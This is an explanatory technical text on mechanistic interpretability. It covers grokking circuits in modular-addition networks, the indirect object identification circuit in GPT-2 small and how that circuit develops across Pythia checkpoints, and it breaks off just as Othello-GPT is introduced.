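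The sum 50 + 80 shows why the network needs more than one frequency. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is the angle of 17, the correct answer. The candidate 18 is 44.6° away, and the cosine of that difference is 0.71. But 25 is only 3.2° away, which gives a cosine of 0.998, so frequency 14 alone barely separates 25 from 17.

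The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The five corresponding cosines all peak at the right answer, c = 17, and largely cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, they sum to 5 at c = 17, where each is 1. At c = 25 they sum to about 1.4, because two are negative. At c = 18 they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which sum to about −2.

### Evidence in the finished network

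A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies, and a network that treated the numbers as unrelated symbols would not be expected to favour any of them. Nanda and colleagues found substantial weight at only six frequencies in the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each number. Later parts of the network used five of these, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

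The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five key frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, the neurons' combined activity followed cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)), as the algorithm predicts, with more than 90% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

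Ablations then tested whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement has no practical importance because the loss was already close to zero, but the loss should have risen if the algorithm had left out something the network needed. Removing the ten output directions and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

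The formula fits 79 neurons poorly, which leaves a gap in the account, but a small one because the ablation results depend little on them. Four more networks that differed only in random seed used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Power and colleagues had already seen a hint of this structure in fully trained networks, where the numbers formed a circle in a plot of the output weights.

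All of this evidence comes from the final weights, so the case for the algorithm would be just as strong if Nanda and colleagues had saved no earlier checkpoints.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the ablations to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and help to explain it. Both measures start from the logits for all input pairs, written as a sum of waves in a and b.

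Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it relied on the Fourier algorithm alone.

Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs alone after removing the five key frequencies and keeping everything else. It measures how well the network would do without the Fourier algorithm. A memorised table has no particular periodic pattern, so it should be spread over many frequencies and lose little when five are removed, while a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm should lose nearly all its performance.

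Both measures depend on frequencies identified at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues found 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the finished network, then used them to calculate the losses at earlier epochs. Someone with only the weights from epoch 3,000 would not have had this list to start from. The method works on earlier checkpoints because the waves are defined by arithmetic modulo 113, not by the weights, so frequency 14 means the same thing at every checkpoint. Features in a dictionary fitted to a finished network's activations may not keep the same meaning at earlier checkpoints.

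"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" also describes a version of excluded loss that does not need the list of key frequencies. It calculates the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest, and the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version still depends on knowing that the network computes with waves, which was discovered by studying a finished network.

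### Three phases of training

The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

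During memorisation, the network fits its training pairs without the key frequencies, so removing them doesn't hurt its performance on those pairs. During circuit formation, excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat. The network still answers the training pairs correctly but relies increasingly on the Fourier algorithm. The sum of its squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

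The test loss drops only during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Until then, the memorised solution still adds noise to the logits on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues checked this by keeping only the key frequencies partway through training, which improved the network's accuracy. The network could therefore generalise better than its test score showed. During cleanup, the weights shrink sharply, and the embedding and output matrices concentrate on fewer frequencies.

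This account depends on checkpoints. The final weights contain the Fourier circuit, but they do not show that a memorised solution came first or that the two coexisted for thousands of epochs. Training and test loss curves would reveal the delay before generalisation but not its cause, because both are flat throughout circuit formation.

Four other seeds went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. They can measure a circuit's growth but not how much further it must grow before the test loss drops, and they suggest developing a theory of such thresholds as future work. Other researchers have since tried to detect the transition early, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of the measures used in grokking research,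 cites several attempts.

### Why the network abandons memorisation

Checkpoints from one run show that the Fourier circuit replaced the memorised solution, but not why. To investigate the cause, Nanda and colleagues trained new networks under different conditions. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that it never formed the circuit. Networks still grokked when dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, replaced weight decay, but not when a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did. The amount of data also mattered. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30–50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once.

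Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, because the network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities in training have a similar effect in such runs.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a theory of the switch. With weight decay, training reduces a total of two terms:

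total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a circuit gives the right answers, larger logits lower the prediction loss by making it more confident, but they require larger weights, which raise the weight decay term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, the total loss falls when the efficient one grows and the other shrinks.

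According to Varma and colleagues, grokking needs three conditions: the network has both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. They tested whether these conditions are sufficient in a simulation with a fixed lookup table for each circuit and a learned strength for each table. With all three conditions, test loss fell after a delay. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the network learned both circuits at the same speed, there was no delay.

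The theory also explains why grokking depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and doesn't need to change. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Below that size the network should tend to memorise, and well above it the network should grok.

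This led Varma and colleagues to predict two behaviours that they believed nobody had reported. A grokked network that continues training on a dataset well below the critical size should return to memorising, which they call ungrokking. A network trained on a dataset close to the critical size may end with a mixture of the two circuits and only middling accuracy on new examples, which they call semi-grokking. They found both, and in the semi-grokking example, test accuracy rose late in training but reached only 83%. They report confirming four new predictions in all.

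These predictions came before the experiments, so they support the theory more strongly than another fit to the original loss curves would. The evidence also differs from that of Nanda and colleagues because researchers can detect ungrokking and semi-grokking from the test accuracy of networks trained on datasets of chosen sizes, without examining the inside of any checkpoint.

*Omnigrok* (2022) offers a rival explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data in many ways that don't generalise, so over a wide range of weight sizes, training loss is low but test loss is high. A network that starts in this range memorises quickly, then drifts slowly towards weights that generalise. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual training setup. Weight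 decay is a cause of the slow drift in both explanations, but only the efficiency theory compares distinct circuits within one network.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

The Fourier multiplication algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues is one of several ways networks learn modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and called this algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal for both numbers, the network learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

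In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of a and b lies at a distance |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| from the centre, on a line whose direction depends only on a + b. Every pair with the same sum therefore falls on the same line through the centre, and the network has only to work out which line it is. This needs absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, and not the multiplication that attention provides. The resulting logits are:

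Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor gives the Pizza a weakness that the Clock lacks. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot use that circle to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. It compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

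Zhong and colleagues used the factor to identify which algorithm a finished network had learned. When they isolated each circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of learned attention. The learned algorithm changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock across networks with increasing attention, and wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Final weights are enough to find this transition because it occurs between architectures rather than during training.

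Most of the networks may use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and for transformers with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those networks to future work. Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the algorithm in their own network, but that result was not enough to infer what a slightly different network would do.

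The Pizza network's final weights also leave its training history uncertain. The network had six circles. Three of them together gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three together gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early to handle pairs that the stronger ones got wrong, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. The final weights are consistent with this conjecture, but testing it would require checkpoints from training.

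### Other groups and a common description

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Rearrangements of five objects form another group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a version of the Fourier algorithm for any finite group. In this algorithm, the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate c. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. For modular addition, each matrix is a rotation, and this sum is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the quantity that Nanda and colleagues found.

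Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks trained on seven groups all used this algorithm. They also calculated restricted and excluded loss for a network trained on rearrangements of five objects and found the same three phases, partly overlapping. The progress measures therefore extend beyond modular addition, at least to closely related tasks. But networks with different seeds learned different sets and numbers of matrices, sometimes in a different order, so an account of when one network learned each part of its solution may not hold for another.

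Their interpretation of the algorithm is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team, led by Stander, analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a mechanism based on cosets instead. A coset is a block of related elements. In arithmetic modulo 6, for example, 1 and 4 form a coset because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The disagreement is about how to describe finished networks, and ablations alone don't settle it.

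McCracken and colleagues try to reconcile the accounts with a more abstract description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem states that if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders for those numbers determine the answer. For example, modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, the only number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, so the network instead uses approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each neuron is active when the answer falls in a certain approximate coset, and the network combines neurons with several frequencies so that only one answer fits them all.

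On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method. McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same pattern in trained networks. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer, which scores 4, beats every other answer by more than 0.4. The three to five frequencies in the networks of Nanda and colleagues are roughly consistent with this result. The two implementations still differ at a lower level, and a researcher who wanted to predict which pairs a Pizza network gets wrong would need to know that it was a Pizza.

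### Which frequencies survive

Nanda and colleagues found different key frequencies for every seed and did not explain why. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the explanation in the initial weights of MLPs without attention. Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency at the start, then trained the network and recorded which ones remained, usually three to five.

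Training was repeated 50 times from each of ten initial embeddings, with a different random MLP and training set each time. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. Its growth rate in the first few steps also mattered. A simple classifier using both quantities separated surviving frequencies from the others with 83.8% accuracy.

When Ding and colleagues then made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This supports the claim that initial strength affects survival, since a correlation alone could have reflected something else about the initial weights. Initial strength does not fully determine the outcome, because networks sometimes revived frequencies that had started at almost zero. These results use weights from the beginning of training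 as evidence and not merely as a control, because the final weights show which frequencies survived but not that they started out stronger.

Initial strength doesn't explain why the numbers form circles at all. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, objects that progress measures describe training only at a high level and don't explain what drives it. He explains it by forces between pairs of numbers. Pairs with the same sum attract each other, pairs with different sums repel each other, and weight decay helps to align pairs along lines from the centre. He tested these rules by simulating 17 moving particles without a neural network, and the particles formed the same circles and grids he had seen in trained transformers. Strengthening the aligning force raised the number of circles from 0 to 56 in 100 simulations. His networks had only two-dimensional embeddings, compared with 128 dimensions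 in the network of Nanda and colleagues, so the forces may not account for training in the larger network.

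## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used them in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out which attention heads identify the indirect object of a sentence, the person who receives something. Later studies followed the same task through the training of other models and found that the models at first preferred the wrong name, but that a similar circuit lasted through most of training.

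### Choosing between two names

The standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects, and with the two names in either order. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one ("Mary" minus "John" in the example). Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, so it gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one (on geometric average). It gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

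The logit difference compares only the two names. The right name received an average probability of only 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 similar prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the right name. The model scored 79.7%, which they describe as within the range Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures measure different things, since a model that continues with some other word fails their test even if it gives Mary a much higher probability than John.

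The model's failures were also concentrated in prompts where the object was "the keys". It failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, it still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts. An average over all templates and objects can therefore hide large differences between sentences that seem interchangeable.

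### Tracing the circuit back from the output

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output, because replacing that output changes everything they compute from it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time, from a sending head to a chosen receiver.

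They paired each sentence with an altered version that used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and there was no right answer. Path patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the network on both sentences and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sending head its output from the altered sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
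3. Run it on the original sentence once more with the recorded input in place, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the route carries information the network uses for the task. The MLPs recompute their outputs in step 2, so a route can pass through them but not through another attention head.

Wang and colleagues began at the end of the network, with the final residual stream as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name mover heads, had a large positive effect on the logit difference. At the last position, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value circuit. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of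 the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit difference. They also attend to names but reduce those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the network hedge, because a confident wrong prediction carries a high loss.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. At the last position, these heads attend mainly to the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to that name. They named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

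The S-inhibition heads supply two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and where its first occurrence stood (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one signal, both or neither had changed. A simple formula approximated the results, with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

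Each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name, and S_tok is 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network then preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal, so in effect the network mainly avoids a position in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, a particular name.

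Wang and colleagues patched the values of the S-inhibition heads and found two groups of earlier heads, both active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend to the token after it, as they would in any repeated sequence. An induction head normally promotes the token it attends to, but here it mainly indicates where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this position, and they did not have time for some checks of the duplicate-token heads.

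They then removed all three name movers at once to make sure they had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little had taken over. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Four closely resemble the ordinary name movers, while the others behave less consistently, and some of them copy John as well as Mary, or John more than Mary. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

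| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first and pass on similar information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
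| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the ordinary name movers are missing |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the altered sentences from the same template, then measuring how well the circuit performed. The average preserves constant information, such as that a head outputs some name, but not which name it was. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value.

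Faithfulness is the absolute gap between the average logit difference of the whole network and that of the circuit, so a smaller gap is better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the whole network's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two independent routes to the right answer and either is sufficient. A researcher who finds only one of them will still get a perfect faithfulness score. But if she then removes that route from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails and the network does not. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test of completeness. For every set of heads K within the circuit, the following gap should be small:

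|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that built K one component at a time, adding whichever increased the gap most, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

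A circuit is minimal if every head in it is necessary, meaning that removing the head noticeably changes performance once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed this test, but some only barely, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues' results for a simpler circuit suggest that the faithfulness score is a weak test. They kept 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and some of the less distinct heads. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, although it lacked heads that they knew the network could use. Faithfulness alone would therefore make the less complete explanation look better. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads did show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps for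 both circuits.

Another problem with the score is that it compares two averages, so a circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can have a gap near zero. The score also depends on what replaces the removed heads, and zeroing them gives noisy results.

Tigges and colleagues call the stricter test the most notable existing method for checking completeness, but they say researchers seldom use it because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation. Their own 80% threshold measures only faithfulness.

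All three scores also depend on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not study and left in place throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of the later ones together made the network unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between positions, but not for everything the network computes.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit predicts new behaviour. If the network identifies the subject by its repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should make it wrongly prefer John more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of cases in which the network preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so extra text alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought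 of these examples without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

### Claims that need only the final weights

Wang and colleagues used only OpenAI's released weights, without training checkpoints, to identify which heads perform the task, what each class of heads does and how much of the performance the circuit recovers. They made no claim about when the circuit formed or in what order its parts appeared. They also ran no control on a randomly initialised network, but that matters less here than it would for a probe, because such a network has no consistent preference for the correct name and so no performance for a circuit to explain.

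"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that dropout during training made the network robust to missing heads and so produced the backup name movers, but it does not test this explanation. Earlier checkpoints would not settle the question, because dropout was present throughout the run. Testing it would require training networks with and without dropout and comparing them.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained much smaller networks from scratch on this task alone. Each input consisted of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and an end marker. The network had to output the name that appeared only once. With six possible names, there are only 60 such sequences.

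A one-layer network with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. Splitting the same number of weights between two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. One head mostly adds the two names together, and the other mostly writes the difference between them:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name cancels out. A network with two layers and one head in each also solved the task, but its second head relied on the first head's output. When that output was removed from the second head's queries, the network lost nearly all its accuracy. As with the Clock and the Pizza, a small change in architecture led to a different algorithm for the same task.

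Adhikari argues that circuits in models like GPT-2 may be needlessly complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. Comparing small networks with GPT-2 cannot establish this, because they also differ in size, architecture, vocabulary and training text. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the small networks' perfect accuracy does not show that they would handle new sequences. Adhikari studied only the fully trained networks, and notes that it is unknown when in training the two heads specialized.

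### Circuits across Pythia's checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit found at the end of training also describes the model earlier in training. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each of the 154 public checkpoints. Indirect object identification was one of their four tasks.

Testing each component separately would have been too slow, because the number of runs grows with the size of the model. The researchers instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which scores every connection in a fixed number of passes through the network. It uses gradients, the same quantities that training uses to adjust the weights, to estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried activations from an altered sentence. In the altered sentence Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes John.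 The researchers then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that met their 80% threshold, and used path patching to confirm what the heads in these circuits did.

Tigges and colleagues applied existing tests for name movers, induction heads and other types to every head in the circuit at each checkpoint, to see when each type appeared. Across model sizes, name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000 of 143,000), during or just before the point at which the models began to solve the task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task soonest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. They suggest that there may be a limit on how early the necessary heads can form, which would explain why the largest models did not learn sooner. Their evidence is that the heads form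 at about the time the models learn the task, and that these heads contribute most to the behaviour.

The heads that perform a role can change long after the circuit has formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The model's performance on the task did not fall, because other heads compensated. Tigges and colleagues think this may be the same kind of self-repair that Wang and colleagues saw after removing the name movers, but they did not investigate how it works.

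They next tested whether the algorithm stayed the same while its parts changed. They worked out the circuit in the final 160-million-parameter model, which has three stages, and measured how much of each stage the known types of head accounted for:

- At the output, they compared the direct effect of name movers and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference with the direct effect of all heads. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared and that the network is about to predict.
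- One stage earlier, they measured the S-inhibition heads' share of the total effect on the name movers.
- At the earliest stage, they measured the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

The shares would have fallen if the model had switched to another method, because unfamiliar heads would have accounted for more of the effect. In the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. Most were above 50%, and the share for the output stage was above 70%. The test excludes the smallest model, which never learned the task.

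These measures support the claim that the algorithm is broadly stable, though they could miss some changes. The output measure combines name movers and copy-suppression heads, so it would not detect a shift from one to the other. The threshold for counting a head as one of these types was low, at 10% on the relevant test, and the test would not detect a different algorithm that used the same kinds of head.

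The circuit in Pythia differs slightly from the one in GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads reduce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but in Pythia they increase it by lowering the logit of the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter Pythia has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger versions do. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the circuits at different checkpoints overlapped in their components. Components entered and left the circuits throughout training, especially in the smaller models, but each model's circuit gradually became more like its final one.

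These findings required checkpoints. The final weights show which heads perform the task at the end of training, but not that a head in layer 4 once did the same job, or that the overall method persisted while individual heads stopped contributing.

### A period below chance

Tigges and colleagues measured stability only after all the types of head were present. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) covers the earlier period, using the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It measures how often each checkpoint gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. A model with no preference would score 0.5.

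Accuracy in all three models began near 0.5, fell well below it, and then rose almost to 1. The 160-million-parameter model reached its lowest accuracy, 0.317, at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. The larger two reached lows of 0.293 and 0.363. The models were not getting worse at predicting text in general. On a fixed sample from the Pile, the smallest model's loss fell steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

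At this stage the models rarely complete the sentence with either name. At the lowest point of the dip in the 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and in nearly 99% of prompts the most likely next word was neither name. The dip therefore reflects a preference between two unlikely words, and someone who read only the model's output would hardly notice it.

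Dahiya and Blondin found the same pattern in nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model from the PolyPythias collection. Three used a different random seed, three a different order of the training data, and three different initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to between 14.7% and 36.3%. Picking the lowest of many checkpoints makes accuracy look somewhat worse than it is, so they also chose the checkpoint using one set of names and measured it on another, and arrived at the same checkpoint. Accuracy was also below chance with new sentence templates, more varied hand-written sentences, and names two tokens long.

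To locate the cause, they replaced the residual stream vectors at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with those from a sentence in which another person, such as Alice, gave the drink. At the lowest point, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model slightly preferred the right name. At the end of training, the same intervention lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects at both checkpoints, so the change came from destroying the information at that position, not from importing another name. Disrupting the first "John" helped at both checkpoints and disrupting "Mary" hurt at both, so the effect reversed only at the second "John".

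Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the heads responsible for the wrong preference. In the 160-million-parameter model, they found that removing any one of 21 heads improved the model's answers, and they fixed this list before testing it on new names and templates. Replacing the outputs of all 21 with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. Doing the same with similar sets of heads in the two larger models raised it by 0.29 and 0.38. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the gain was statistically clear in the two smaller models but not in the largest.

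These heads copy whatever name they read. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads collected from the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name there. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit for "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit for the substituted name rose by 2.3. A head that merely favoured the repeated name would not follow the substitution.

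The models recover when they learn to suppress the repeated name. In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose removal reduced the logit difference most, then followed it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this is head 9 in layer 8. At the lowest point, less than 1% of its attention from the last position went to the second "John", and it hardly affected that name's logit. A thousand steps later, the share was 85%. By the end of training it was 93%, and the head strongly lowered the repeated name's logit.

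To test whether learning in this one head could account for the recovery, they copied its final weights into the same position in the early model and left all other weights unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and accuracy from 0.317 to 0.687. The transplant closed 35% of the gap between the early and finished models at 160 million parameters, 68% at 410 million and 41% at 1 billion. The suppressing head is therefore an important part of the recovery, but other changes must account for the rest. Even without the head, the finished 160-million-parameter model chose the right name 78% of the time.

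Dahiya and Blondin found a related reversal in two of the GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. At step 1,500, removing information about the repeated name from the first MLP's output improved the logit difference, but at the end of training the same removal reduced it by more than 4. The head that later became the most important suppressor had almost no effect at step 1,500. OpenAI's GPT-2 small may not have gone through the same stage. OLMo-1B has a similar reversal, though its accuracy at the early checkpoint, 0.437, was only a little below chance.

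### Why both findings can be true

The two Pythia studies cover different parts of training. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm hardly changes once the circuit is complete. The below-chance period ends earlier, while the circuit is still forming. Their method could not easily have detected this period, because it is designed to find components that reproduce successful performance. They note that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful.

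The 21 copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin list for the 160-million-parameter model include head 6 in layer 4. This is apparently the same head that Tigges and colleagues saw become a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, almost exactly when the model's preference was at its worst. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so if nothing directs it away from John, it can help the wrong name as easily as the right one. Neither study makes this comparison, and one head is weak evidence. But Dahiya and Blondin also report that the combined contribution of the 21 heads eventually changes from harmful to helpful, which suggests that copying, a useful part of the final circuit, developed before the parts that direct it.

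In the finished model, copying and suppression work together, with no sign that one developed before the other. Head 6 in layer 4 would not appear as a name mover, because it stopped acting as one long before training ended. This limits what anyone can infer from the account by Wang and colleagues about how GPT-2 small learned the task, but it does not weaken their account of the finished network.

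The checkpoints also don't show why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppressing a repeated name may be useless until the model has begun to promote it, or that the order may depend on the training text. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change the data, or interfere with copying during training, and see whether suppression still develops at the same time.

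## The board state inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used it to test whether language models only memorise surface statistics or represent the process that produces the text. They trained it only on lists of moves, then found that they could read the position of every disc from its activations. Their evidence comes from fully trained networks and one comparison with an untrained network.

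### A transformer trained on lists of moves

Othello begins with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Black and White take turns placing a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal, so whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs in up to eight directions. A list of moves does not directly show these colours, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

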